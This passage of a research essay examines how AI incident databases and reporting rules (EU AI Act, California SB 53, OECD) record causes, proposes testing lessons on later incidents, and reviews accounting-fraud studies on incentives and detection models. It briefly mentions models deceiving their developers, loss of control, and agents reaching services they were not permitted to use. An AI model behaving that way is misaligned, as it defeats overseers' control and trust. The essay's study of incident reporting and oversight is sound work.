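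Coding of this kind involves a lot of judgement. Two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, and of all the labels either person assigned, 66% were assigned by both. Popchanovska and colleagues also left duplicates in, so an incident in all three databases could count three times. They conclude that AI failures rarely come from isolated technical defects, but they add that their study did not systematically establish causes, so I would treat the conclusion as an informed impression. They leave to future work whether any response stopped similar incidents from recurring.

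### What reporting rules ask about causes

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, because regulators can demand facts that a journalist cannot. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main rules and templates in July 2026.

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death and two after an infrastructure disruption. The European Commission's template has two open questions about causes, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and companies can wait until a final report to give the definitive root cause. A draft code of practice for developers of general-purpose models went further and called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the factors behind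 the model's harmful output, according to Ezell and colleagues.

California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents" at developers of the most advanced models. Some of its categories include a cause in their definition, such as loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. But a report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, so a company could comply without explaining why the incident happened.

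The OECD's voluntary reporting framework has the most detailed questions. The reporter states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, chooses from categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. If the retailer in the mattress case mentioned the manager's decision, it would probably list it under human error.

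As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, none of these rules includes a direct question about deadlines or overruled objections. An open question at least allows an organisation-level answer, but the mattress retailer could truthfully write only that its update program had kept withdrawn pages. It would be better to ask whether any tester's objection was still open on launch day, because the answer is yes or no and a regulator could check it. Regulators would also need to ask the same question about launches that went well.

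The rules also exclude most near misses. The EU definition requires actual harm, and SB 53 makes an exception only for models that deceive their developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, though other hazardous industries routinely use them as warnings.

### Testing old lessons on new incidents

The survey by Sidhu and colleagues lists no study that draws lessons from earlier AI incidents and tests them on later ones, and there may well be none. The studies it lists mostly count types of harm, compare developers' worries with the harms that occurred, or infer causes from individual reports. Forecasts of the number of incidents would not test such lessons either, because a forecaster can get the total right without knowing which systems will fail.

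Hoffmann's study comes closest. Its six mechanisms came from a review of more than 200 incidents, and a random sample of 200 showed that they still applied after the database had grown by over 50%. But this tested whether the categories could describe incidents that had already happened. A scheme with a category for every incident will pass that test even if it is useless for deciding which systems to inspect.

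A proper test would split the incidents by date. Suppose that researchers use incidents up to the end of 2024 to form lessons, and the following two years to test them. They would need to:

1. List the AI deployments in use at the start of 2025, or take a random sample of them.
2. Code each early incident at the component, class, organisation and industry levels, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.
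3. Turn the most frequent causes at each level into rules that an inspector could apply, and publish the rules.
4. Apply every rule to every listed deployment, using only facts from before 2025.
5. Record which deployments fail in the next two years, counting each incident once however many articles cover it.
6. Calculate coverage, precision and lift for each rule.

The fourth step matters most for organisation-level rules, which are the easiest to fit in hindsight. The researchers would also have to exclude articles published after the split about earlier incidents, since a later investigation may have drawn on later failures.

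Language models make this separation harder. If a model was trained on news from 2025, its training data may show which systems went on to fail, and this could affect how it codes an incident from 2023. Researchers could use a model whose training data ends before the split, or use human coders and accept a smaller sample. The categories must also come from the early period. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most current incidents under "other". But if researchers added categories after seeing the later incidents, they would be fitting the lessons to those incidents.

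A change in how a database collects incidents can look like a change in the incidents. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a collection method that its incident monitor used only until November 2024. If a study compared incidents from before and after the end of that year, nearly all the earlier cases would come from the old method and all the later ones from the new. The AI Incident Database might be safer for this comparison, although its growth also depends on how many people submit reports.

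Broad lessons have a lower maximum lift than narrow ones, so comparing them by lift is unfair. One fairer test would have each team of coders rank the deployments from most to least worrying according to its own lesson, and then compare how many failures appear in each team's top 100. An industry-level lesson that applies equally to every deployment could not rank them, so it would do no better than chance.

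### Why there is no comparison group

Coverage is the only one of the three scores that researchers could calculate from incidents alone. If 60 of 100 later incidents followed a rushed launch, a rule about rushed launches has a coverage of 60%. Lift is coverage divided by the share of all deployments that the rule flags, and no incident database contains that share. The lift would be 3 if 20% of all deployments were rushed, but only 1 if 60% were, which would make the rule useless for choosing which deployments to inspect.

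Hoffmann argues that the risk of harm is only weakly related to how capable a model is, citing many examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems. But such systems have been in use for longer and may be far more numerous. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many simple and advanced systems there are, or how often people use them.

Researchers could fill the gap by examining a random sample of deployments instead of every one. They would use the sample to estimate the share of deployments that a rule flags, then divide coverage by that share to get the lift. To get precision, they would also need the overall failure rate, which they would multiply by the lift. In the invented example with 1,000 chatbots, a sample would show that about 40% had launched over an open objection. Coverage was 80%, so the lift is about 2, and with a failure rate of 2% the precision is about 4%.

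Comparing the failures only with deployments that had no incident can exaggerate the advantage of the specific lesson. In the same example, 6 of the 980 chatbots that did not fail ran the faulty update program, or about 0.6%. Dividing the component-level coverage of 20% by this figure gives 33, when the true lift is 20. The error is negligible for the organisation-level rule. Sampling from all deployments, including those that later fail, avoids the problem, but the sample would have to be large, because 200 chatbots chosen at random would include only about two with the faulty program.

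In practice, nobody has a list of AI systems to sample from, because companies announce their main products but not every internal tool. It is also unclear what the list should include. If thousands of businesses build chatbots on one model, a researcher could count the model once or count every chatbot.

The EU may provide a partial answer. The Commission's template identifies a product by its number in an EU database, so a regulator could in principle match incident reports to a register of similar products and see which products had no reports. This would allow it to test some component-level and class-level rules for the kinds of system the register covers. Testing organisation-level rules would require facts about each launch, such as whether testers had objected, for products both with and without incidents.

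A deployment with no recorded incident may also have failed without anyone reporting it. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors missed 38.3% of the incidents, which people reported instead. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that reports to the US aviation regulator cover 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, but no one has a comparable figure for AI incidents.

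For now, the most feasible test is for a large AI company to study its own launches. It has records of when it planned and made each launch, along with its testers' objections and its engineers' incident reports. It could form rules from one year's failures and score them on the next year's launches, including those that went well. McGregor's point about liability suggests it would be reluctant to publish the results. Even an honest internal test would cover only three of the four levels well, because all launches in the same year face much the same rivals.

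## Whether incentive pressure goes with accounting fraud

Research on accounting fraud has the comparison group that AI incident databases lack. Companies listed on US stock exchanges publish what their top executives earn and own each year. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, accuses a company of falsifying its accounts, it states which years the false figures cover. Researchers can look up the executives' incentives around that time and compare them with incentives at thousands of companies that the SEC never accused. Many of those companies had executives with just as much to gain from cheating.

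Most of these studies test organisation-level explanations, such as how a company pays its managers, and a few test an industry-level one, competition. They provide little evidence about component-level or class-level lessons. Fraud also differs from most AI incidents because somebody intends to deceive. A finance director who records imaginary sales knows that they are imaginary, while a manager who rushes a chatbot to launch may believe that it works. Studies of fraud can't show how often haste causes honest mistakes.

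### The fraud triangle and its measurement

The fraud triangle is the theory that fraud requires pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. It goes back to Donald Cressey, an American criminologist who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers around 1950. They typically had a financial problem they could not bring themselves to tell anyone about. They held a position of trust that let them take money unnoticed, and they had persuaded themselves that taking it was acceptable, perhaps because they meant to pay it back.

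In 2002, soon after Enron collapsed, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants built the theory into an auditing standard, SAS 99, which required auditors to look for three kinds of risk factors: incentives or pressures, opportunities, and attitudes or rationalisations. The pressures include stiff competition, investors' profit expectations and pay that depends on ambitious targets. The standard describes such factors as often present where there is fraud, which is a claim about coverage. Their lift could still be close to 1, because most honest companies also have competitors and profit targets.

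"Incentives or pressures" covers both a manager who will lose her job if she misses a target and a manager who will get rich if the share price rises. Deployment pressure is more like the first. Researchers mostly study the second, because companies publish their executives' shareholdings but not the threats their executives face. They usually measure this incentive by how many dollars an executive gains when the share price rises by 1%, which financial economists call delta.

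Researchers also need a measure of fraud. Some use SEC enforcement cases, shareholder lawsuits, or restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Others use discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accounting adjustments that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's business. Researchers can calculate discretionary accruals for nearly every company, but a large unexplained adjustment may be legal.

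### Shares, options and accusations of fraud

Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies that it had not accused. They measured executives' incentives from shares and options in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud. But their sample included only about 50 frauds, so they could have missed a modest effect.

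An undated Compliance Week notice, *Link Between Executive Comp and Accounting Fraud*, reports the opposite result. Professors at three universities studied 50 frauds and found that fraud became more likely as stock made up more of executives' pay. The notice probably describes an early draft of the study by Erickson and colleagues. If so, the link disappeared when the researchers ran further tests.

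In the same year, Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, did find a link, but only for stock options, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Chief executives whose options gained more from a rising share price were more likely to misreport. Ordinary shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payments, salary and bonuses had no significant effect. Burns and Kedia argue that options limit what a chief executive loses if someone discovers the misreporting, since an option can't be worth less than zero. They compared 266 cases, each a company in one year, with every other company in a database of large US firms.

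*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) counted ten such studies, of which eight found some positive link and two found none. The eight differed on which kind of pay mattered. One covered many of the same years as Erickson and colleagues, also used SEC cases, and found a strong link for shares that executives were free to sell.

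Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker then used a larger sample of 13,706 yearly records of chief executives from 2001 to 2005. They divided the executives into fifths by delta. In the lowest fifth, the median chief executive gained about $24,000 from a 1% rise in the share price, compared with $1.8 million in the highest. Their counts let us calculate the lift of a rule that flags the highest fifth.

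| Chief executive's delta | Restatements | Lawsuits | SEC cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 68 | 45 | 12 |
| Second fifth | 98 | 66 | 33 |
| Middle fifth | 108 | 90 | 27 |
| Fourth fifth | 99 | 131 | 45 |
| Highest fifth | 91 | 132 | 40 |
| Lift for the highest fifth | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.27 |

A rule that flags a fifth of all cases could have a lift of up to 5, so even the 1.42 for lawsuits is low. An auditor who inspected only the highest fifth would find about a quarter of the SEC cases. These figures also don't come from an out-of-sample test.

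The raw counts also don't separate incentives from other differences between companies. Chief executives with large holdings, for example, tend to run bigger, faster-growing companies. Armstrong and colleagues therefore predicted the strength of each chief executive's incentives from the company's size, growth, risk and board and the chief executive's time in the job. They then formed 4,559 pairs of companies with similar predicted incentives but different actual ones.

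The positive link disappeared, and in some comparisons it reversed. Among pairs that matched a chief executive in the highest fifth for incentives with one in the fourth, the SEC alleged fraud at 9 companies with the stronger incentives and 29 with the weaker ones. Only a large unmeasured difference between the paired companies could explain this result away. In the following year, the companies with stronger incentives had 31 restatements and those with weaker incentives had 55, but a fairly small unmeasured difference could account for that gap.

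One explanation is that large shareholdings give executives a reason to protect the company. So delta had some value as a warning sign, but cutting chief executives' shareholdings might not have prevented any fraud. Most of the pairs differed by only one fifth, though, so the study is weak evidence about what would happen if a company changed its incentives drastically.

### Incentives to take risks

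Three years later, a team that included two of the same researchers argued that earlier studies had measured the wrong incentive. Suppose that two chief executives each hold options to buy their company's shares at $10. The first company's shares trade at $30, so its chief executive's options are already worth $20 each and would lose value if the price fell. The second company's shares trade at $10, so its chief executive would make nothing by using the options today and has little to lose from a fall in the price but a lot to gain from a rise.

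Fraud is a gamble. It can raise the share price, but companies lose 38% of their market value on average after SEC enforcement, according to research cited in Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*. An executive with a high delta, meaning one whose wealth depends heavily on the share price, gains more if the fraud succeeds but loses more if it is caught, so delta's overall effect is unclear. A better measure of the temptation is vega, which is how much an executive gains when the share price becomes more volatile.

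The team analysed 20,445 yearly records from 2,446 companies between 1992 and 2009. Companies with higher vega had more discretionary accruals, more restatements for fraud or misrepresentation, and more SEC cases. Delta's link to misreporting disappeared in nearly every test after the team controlled for vega. Misreporting also increased within the same companies when their vega rose, so permanent differences between companies could not explain the result.

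Companies in the highest tenth by vega were about three percentage points more likely to have a restatement than those in the lowest tenth, and about two points more likely to face an SEC case, with other factors held constant. The average probabilities were 3% and 2%. If these effects rise evenly across the range, the highest tenth has a lift of about 1.5 for each outcome, out of a possible 10. So even where the link looked strongest, most companies with high vega had no known fraud.

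The result may not reflect cause and effect either. Mayberry, Park and Xu (2021), in *Risk-Taking Incentives and Earnings Management*, reproduced it but found that it disappeared when they controlled for growth opportunities and for how hard a company is to monitor. In Duke University's summary of their work, *Risk-Taking Incentives and Earnings Management* (2020), they explain that boards grant more options when a company has a chance to grow, which is also when executives have more reason to inflate profits. Boards also rely on options when they can't easily see what executives are doing, when cheating is also easier. Executives who like risk may seek out jobs with a lot of options, and might cheat anyway.

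To address the last possibility, they used a change in US accounting rules that required companies to count options as an expense. Companies then granted fewer options for reasons unrelated to their executives' taste for risk. If options caused misreporting, companies that cut them should have misreported less, but the researchers again found no link.

The 2013 study also controlled for growth, using the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, so the disagreement is partly about how well to measure growth. Controlling for growth at all is also a problem, because a company whose investors expect rapid growth is under pressure to report it. Mayberry and colleagues held growth opportunities constant, so they tested whether options matter in addition to that pressure. Their result is good evidence against blaming options but much weaker evidence against blaming pressure.

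### Promotion contests, Chinese companies and competition

Executives also compete with colleagues for the top job. Haß, Müller and Vergauwe (2015), in *Tournament incentives and corporate fraud*, measured the prize as the gap between the chief executive's pay and the median pay of the executives below. They used 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1994 and 2004. Companies with a wider gap were more likely to have a fraud, even after the researchers controlled for the chief executive's own incentives.

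This is closer to a race between AI developers than a study of shareholdings is, because each contestant wants to look better than the others. But the contest takes place inside one company. A wide pay gap can also mean that the chief executive is unusually powerful or skilled. The researchers tried to rule out both explanations but still warn against treating the link as causal.

Another study, *Equity Incentives and Corporate Fraud in China* by Haß, Tarsalewska and Zhan, covered companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2010. It matched each of 309 companies that had faced enforcement action over misleading accounts or disclosures with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. It measured incentives by the fraction of a company's shares that its managers owned. An increase of one standard deviation in that fraction, a typical amount of variation between companies,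 raised the likelihood of fraud by only about 3%.

In that study, the link between incentives and fraud was significant only after a 2005 reform made the shares of state-owned companies tradable, which meant managers could sell at an inflated price. The link was also stronger in state-owned companies, where Haß and colleagues expected weaker monitoring and milder punishment, and in regions with less developed legal systems. These results fit the fraud triangle, in which pressure leads to fraud only when there is an opportunity. A company that can't change what its managers stand to gain may therefore still be able to prevent fraud by watching them more closely.

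Du Pon's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Competition, Cost Analytics, and Offsetting Strategies*, is a rare direct comparison of industry and company features as predictors of fraud. Fraud was more common where customers could more easily switch to a rival's product. An increase of one standard deviation in ease of switching went with a 44% higher probability of fraud than average. The figure was 34% for the threat of new competitors and 23% for market size. Ease of switching had a stronger association with fraud than any company-level variable except company size.

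That result supports an industry-level lesson, although Du Pon acknowledges that earlier studies conflict. One found more fraud in competitive industries, and another found less fraud at companies whose products resembled their rivals'. A factor that researchers measure less accurately will also usually look less important than it is, and they may measure how honestly managers treat bad news less accurately than how easily customers switch products.

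Du Pon also found a stronger link between competition and fraud in industries where companies widely used outdated methods for working out what their products cost. In those industries, the same increase in ease of switching went with a 97% higher probability of fraud, compared with 35% elsewhere. Outdated methods can lead managers to set bad prices, miss their profit targets and hide the reason. If this explanation is right, a company could reduce the risk of fraud by replacing its costing system, even if its industry remained just as competitive.

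### An experiment with unmet goals

In an experiment, researchers can create the pressure themselves instead of searching for similar companies. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked people to make words from sets of letters, check their own work and report how many they had made. They told some people to do their best and gave others a specific target. Some of those with a target could also earn money by reaching it.

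People who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than people who were just doing their best. This was true with or without a bonus, and the tendency was strongest among people who fell just short. So a target can encourage cheating even without a bonus, an effect that most studies of executive pay could not detect.

Because the researchers decided who got a target, differences in personality are unlikely to explain why one group cheated more. They did not decide who would fall just short, so the finding about those people is less secure. Lying about a word game also differs greatly from falsifying a company's accounts, which takes months, involves colleagues and can end in prison. But the experiment supports a narrower lesson than "pressure causes cheating", which is to look hardest at results that only just meet a target. An auditor could do that with quarterly profits,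 and an AI company with safety tests that a model barely passes in the week before its launch.

Bonuses may work in a similar way. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that bonus plans and market pressure jointly affect how managers report profits. Many plans stop paying extra once profits pass a maximum, and the paper attributes manipulation above that point mainly to managers' shares and options. The same manager could therefore respond to different incentives in a good year and a bad one.

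### Why the answer changes with the measure and the match

Two studies of stock options show that the result depends heavily on how incentives are measured. One, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise in both their papers, found more restatements when chief executives held options that were already worth a lot. But *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found more manipulation when chief executives held more options that were currently worthless, and when they owned fewer shares. Pressure could explain either result, since the first group had a fortune to protect and the second was desperate for the price to rise. Because the theory that pressure causes fraud fits both findings so easily, neither gives it much support.

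The measures of fraud also overlap little. Of the 157 yearly records with an SEC case in the 2010 study, 27 also had a restatement, 55 also had a lawsuit, and only 13 had all three. Part of the mismatch comes from timing, because the researchers counted only the first year of each event. Even so, researchers who choose different measures will study largely different companies.

The method of comparison can change the answer even when the companies stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues put together a sample like the one that Erickson and colleagues had used and analysed it in three ways:

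- A standard regression showed no link between delta and SEC cases.
- A regression that took account of how the companies had been paired showed a positive link, mainly for chief executives with the strongest incentives.
- Their own matching method showed a positive link at the top of the range and a negative one at the bottom.

They also noted that the results seemed to depend on the years studied. A reader of only one of these analyses could become confident in an answer that the other two do not support.

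Matching can also hide the cause a researcher is looking for. Most of these studies compare an accused company with another in the same industry, which makes sense for studying pay. But two companies in the same industry face much the same competition, so, as Du Pon points out, the comparison cannot show whether competition contributes to fraud.

An investigator who concludes only that "pressure contributed to the failure" has therefore not given a testable lesson. The investigator needs to name who was under pressure, what they stood to gain or lose, and what would have stopped them from acting on it. In the mattress case, the lesson might be that managers whose bonus depends on a launch date should not be able to overrule a tester. The fraud studies don't guarantee that a rule flagging such managers would have a high lift, but the rule could at least be tested and found wrong.

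### Fraud that nobody found

All these studies can include only frauds that were discovered or accounts that look suspicious. As the 2013 study acknowledges, a test based on SEC cases partly measures whom the SEC catches. Suppose that 1,000 companies with generous options and 1,000 without them each commit 40 frauds. If investigators catch 30% of the frauds in the first group and 10% in the second, they will find 12 and 4, and options will appear to triple the risk of fraud even though they have no effect on it.

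Something like this could explain why lawsuits rose so steeply with delta in the table above while restatements did not. Chief executives with a high delta tend to run large companies, which lawyers may prefer to sue because there is more money to recover. The bias can also work the other way. Haß and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese state-owned companies face less scrutiny, so the recorded cases may understate how much fraud those companies commit.

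*Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, by Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, gives an idea of how much researchers may be missing. It stud​ies backdating, in which a company pretends it granted options on an earlier day when its share price was lower. Among companies with a 95% probability of having seriously misstated their profits this way, only 11.5% later issued a restatement.

The companies that did restate were larger, had more independent boards and were more likely to have a finance chief who had played no part in the backdating. A researcher who uses restatements to measure misconduct could conclude that independent boards encourage it, when they may only make a company more likely to admit it.

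Curtis and colleagues avoided part of the problem by searching for one type of misconduct themselves instead of relying on companies to admit it. A class-level search like this can supply better data for testing an organisation-level lesson. Independent evaluators could do the same with AI by searching several companies' test logs for one class of fault, such as agents reaching a service they were not supposed to use. If they searched every company's logs equally thoroughly, they could check whether the fault was more common in tests that had a release deadline.

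## Whether pressure predicts fraud in later years

The studies of executive pay looked for patterns in frauds that had already come to light. An auditor choosing which companies to inspect has a harder job, because nearly every company on the list is honest. Several research groups have built models for this job, some of which include measures of pressure. Few researchers have tested whether pressure alone predicts fraud in later years, and the results so far give only modest support for the idea.

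Researchers use "predict" for three tasks. They may pick out the misreporting companies in the data they used to build a model, judge whether new accounts are already false, or forecast that a company will misreport in a later year, which is the only one of the three that gives anyone a chance to prevent a fraud.

### Why a strong association can predict badly

*Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) compared about 600 yearly records in which the SEC alleged that a company had overstated its profits with about 167,000 yearly records of listed companies in general. It measured pressure partly by whether a company had issued shares or debt that year, since companies raising money want their profits to look good. Companies had done so in 93.2% of the misstating years and 82.6% of all years. In a sample this large, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be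 due to chance. The odds of a misstatement were nearly three times as high in years when a company raised money as in other years.

This rule is almost useless for choosing companies to inspect, because most of the honest companies were raising money, as were nearly all the fraudulent ones. It flags 93.2% of the records that contain a misstatement and 82.6% of all records, so its lift is about 1.13 (0.932 ÷ 0.826). If 0.37% of all records contain a misstatement, about 0.42% of the flagged ones do.

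### Models based on the fraud triangle

In *Detecting and predicting financial statement fraud*, Skousen, Smith and Wright (2009) used publicly available figures to represent the three parts of the fraud triangle: pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. They compared these figures between fraudulent companies and a matched sample of companies with no known fraud. Five measures of pressure and two of opportunity were significantly related to fraud. Companies were more likely to commit fraud when their assets grew fast, when they needed more cash and when they relied on outside finance, and less likely when they added independent members to the audit committee.

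The significant measures also helped to sort the sample into fraudulent and honest companies. But fraud is far more common in a matched sample than in the stock market, which makes any model look better than it would in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly classifies 75% of fraudulent companies and 75% of honest ones. If half the companies are fraudulent, 75% of those it flags will be fraudulent, but if only 0.37% are, that share falls to 1.1%.

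A high classification rate may be no better than a guess if most of the companies are honest. Lou and Wang (2009), in *Fraud Risk Factor Of The Fraud Triangle*, built a similar model from 97 fraudulent companies in Taiwan and 467 matched honest ones. It classified 86.5% correctly, but calling every company honest would have scored 82.8%. The model's measures of pressure included debt, missed profit forecasts and the share of their own stock that directors had pledged as security for loans. The model also used past restatements and changes of auditor, so its overall score doesn't show how much the pressure measures contributed.

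The earlier thesis *An Empirical Investigation of the Relevance and Predictive Ability* (Skousen, 2004) explains that the model was for people who rely on public information, not for auditors. An auditor can see internal sales targets and ask who will lose a bonus. Pressure might therefore predict fraud better for people with access to internal information than these models suggest, but nobody can check that from published accounts.

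### The F-score and its false alarms

Dechow and colleagues deliberately compared misstating companies with the whole market instead of a matched sample, so that users could see the error rates they would face in practice. They read 2,190 SEC enforcement releases and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. Their basic model has seven inputs:

- a broad measure of accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate profit from cash
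- the change in money owed by customers
- the change in inventory
- the share of assets that are "soft", meaning neither cash nor property and equipment
- the change in cash sales
- the change in return on assets
- whether the company issued shares or debt

The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a number *x*. It converts *x* into a probability and divides by the average rate of misstatement:

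F-score = [e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)] ÷ 0.0037

For Enron in 2000, *x* was −4.575. This gives a probability of about 1.02% and an F-score of 2.76, so Enron looked nearly three times as likely to be misstating its accounts as an average company.

Adding more measures of market pressure did not improve detection. Dechow and colleagues expected managers of highly valued companies to fear disappointing investors, so they added the company's recent stock returns to one version of the model. The returns were statistically significant, but in that version the highest-scoring fifth of records contained 48% of the misstatements, compared with 51% in the basic version. The two versions covered somewhat different records, so the small drop means little.

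The need for cash, which Skousen and colleagues had linked to fraud, did not differ significantly between misstating companies and the market. Dechow and colleagues left out executive pay and governance because the data existed only for limited samples or had to be collected by hand. The F-score is therefore a reasonable test of whether knowing that a company is raising money helps to detect fraud, but it does not test executive pay or governance.

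We can use their figures to calculate the false alarms at the rate of fraud the SEC actually alleged. The basic model's sample had 133,461 yearly records, of which 494 (0.37%) contained an alleged misstatement.

| F-score above | Flagged | Misstatements flagged | False alarms | Precision | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 48,621 | 339 | 48,282 | 0.7% | 69% | 1.9 |
| 2.45 | 6,758 | 93 | 6,665 | 1.4% | 19% | 3.7 |

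At the lower cutoff, 99.3% of the flagged records are false alarms, or 142 for every misstatement. The higher cutoff roughly halves the ratio, to 72 false alarms per misstatement, but misses four-fifths of the misstatements. At the lower cutoff, the F-score resembles the organisation-level rule in the invented chatbot example in breadth and lift. That rule's precision was higher, at 4%, because chatbot failures were over five times as common as alleged misstatements.

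Some of these false alarms may be frauds that the SEC never pursued. *Prevention is Better than Cure*, a 2024 manuscript, cites estimates that two-thirds of misreporting goes undetected. If the F-score flags the undetected cases at the same rate as the known ones, about 98% of its flags are still wrong. The table may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the weights came from the same records.

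The measured rate of fraud depends heavily on the study. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* covers 48,746 yearly records of Chinese listed companies and counts fraud in 6,790 of them, about 14%. On these records, a model with the F-score's error rates would have a precision of about 23%, although it would be no better than the F-score at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones.

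Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on their cost. Dechow and colleagues expect auditors to prefer a low cutoff, since missing a misstatement can lead to a lawsuit while a false alarm may only lose them a client. Investors may weigh the two errors differently. The Kelley School of Business describes a comparison of seven fraud models that found the M-Score, one of the first, the most economical for investors. Newer models had nearly twice its success rate but raised many more false alarms. Daniel Beneish, who devised the M-Score in the late 1990s, co-authored the comparison and so has an interest in the result, but it is sensible to count the cost of both kinds of error.

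### Raw accounting items against theory-based ratios

In 2020 Bao, Ke and colleagues published a machine-learning model that uses 28 items taken directly from a company's accounts, such as inventory, total debt and income taxes. The method, called RUSBoost, builds many small decision trees one after another, each giving more weight to the records that earlier trees misclassified. Because fraud is rare, each round uses all the fraudulent records but only a random sample of the rest.

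The researchers tested the model on years later than those in its training data. To score companies in 2003, they trained it on records from 1991 to 2001, leaving a gap because frauds take time to come to light. They then moved forward a year at a time until 2008, and each year looked at the 1% of companies with the highest scores, or roughly 60. Their benchmark was logistic regression, the method behind the F-score, using 14 financial ratios.

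The comparison bears on how general a lesson should be. *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), the researchers' own post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that experts often choose ratios using theories about when managers have a reason to cheat. The ratios should concentrate the useful information if those theories are right, but turning 28 items into 14 ratios loses some of it if the theories are incomplete.

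However, the comparison is only a loose test of the levels used for AI incidents, because inventory totals and ratios are different kinds of things from technical faults and management habits. Theory also influenced both sides of the comparison, because the researchers picked the raw items from those used to calculate the ratios.

The published comparison also changed the data and the method together, so it can't show which of them mattered. An earlier draft, *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2015), used the same method, logistic regression, on 24 raw items and on two sets of ratios. Each model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest record, so guessing scores 0.5. The model using raw items scored 0.747, and the two using ratios scored 0.638 and 0.654.

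Across the market as a whole, the more detailed data did clearly better. But among the top 1% of companies, the draft reports no significant difference between raw items and ratios, so a regulator that can investigate only a few dozen companies a year would have gained little from the extra detail.

### Repeat frauds and the corrected scores

The published model seemed to do better than the ratios. Over six years, its top 1% included 16 fraudulent records, while theirs included 9. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that much of this advantage came from frauds that lasted several years.

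Delphi Corporation's fraud ran from 2000 to 2004. A model trained on Delphi's early fraudulent years could learn to recognise the company, and then appear to predict fraud when it flagged Delphi in 2003. Nobody could have trained that model in 2003, because the SEC did not publish its case until 2006.

Bao and colleagues knew about this problem and said they solved it by relabelling a fraud's early years as honest in the training data if the fraud continued into the test year. But 17 of the 413 cases, including Delphi's, had a gap in the data, and the researchers had given the records on either side of the gap different case numbers. Their program therefore treated these records as separate frauds and left the early years labelled as fraud. Those 17 cases accounted for 10 of the model's 16 successes. When Walker restored the original case numbers, the successes fell to 9 and the precision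 fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.63% reported for the ratios.

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) said in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* that their conclusions still held. In a 2022 correction, they conceded that an error had inflated the model's performance. Gow (2022) gives the corrected results in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, and the scores for the ratios follow from them.

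| Measure, 2003–2008 | Raw items with machine learning | Ratios with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, as published | 0.725 | 0.672 |
| AUC, corrected | 0.723 | 0.671 |
| Frauds in the top 1%, as published | 16 | 9 |
| Frauds in the top 1%, corrected | 10 | 8 |
| Ranking score for the top 1%, as published | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| Ranking score for the top 1%, corrected | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The ranking score gives more credit for frauds near the top of the list, so the raw-item model could include two more frauds and still score lower. Walker later put the corrected count at 8 for each model. Gow argues that the correction overturns the paper's central result and that the journal should retract the paper, perhaps publishing a corrected version as well. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, criticises the journal for not asking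 how the error arose. The journal closed its inquiry after its reviewers judged that misconduct had not been definitively established.

After the correction, the raw items still rank the whole market better than the ratios do. Among the companies that a regulator would investigate, neither model has a clear advantage, since a difference of two frauds in six years could easily be luck. About 350 of roughly 360 flagged records are false alarms, so neither model could justify an accusation.

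How repeat frauds were handled affected the results more than the choice between raw items and ratios. In the 2015 draft, the model was trained on some of the same frauds it was tested on, and 18.6% of the top 1% of its ranking for 2003–2005 were frauds. The share was about 8% in the published version and about 4% in Walker's rerun. The versions differed in other ways too, but the draft made the model look far more useful than it was.

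The proposed test of AI lessons on later incidents could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher split 2026 at the start of July, OpenAI's trouble with its package service would fall in both halves. A rule to flag tests that use that service would then count as a success in the second half for flagging an incident that was already under way.

### Forecasts made before the fraud

A model that detects misstatements in this year's accounts may do so too late to prevent them. The F-score rises, on average, for up to three years before a misstatement, but *Prevention is Better than Cure* notes that the score was not designed to predict future misstatements.

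The most direct test of whether pressure and governance predict fraud in later years is *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2004). Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that managers misreport mainly to keep their jobs when performance is poor. Their theory predicts that a chief executive who needs the support of a large group, such as a big board, is easier to remove and so has more reason to hide bad results. They estimated the pay and dividends expected from each company's governance and reported performance, then used departures from those estimates to forecast fraud one to two years ahead.

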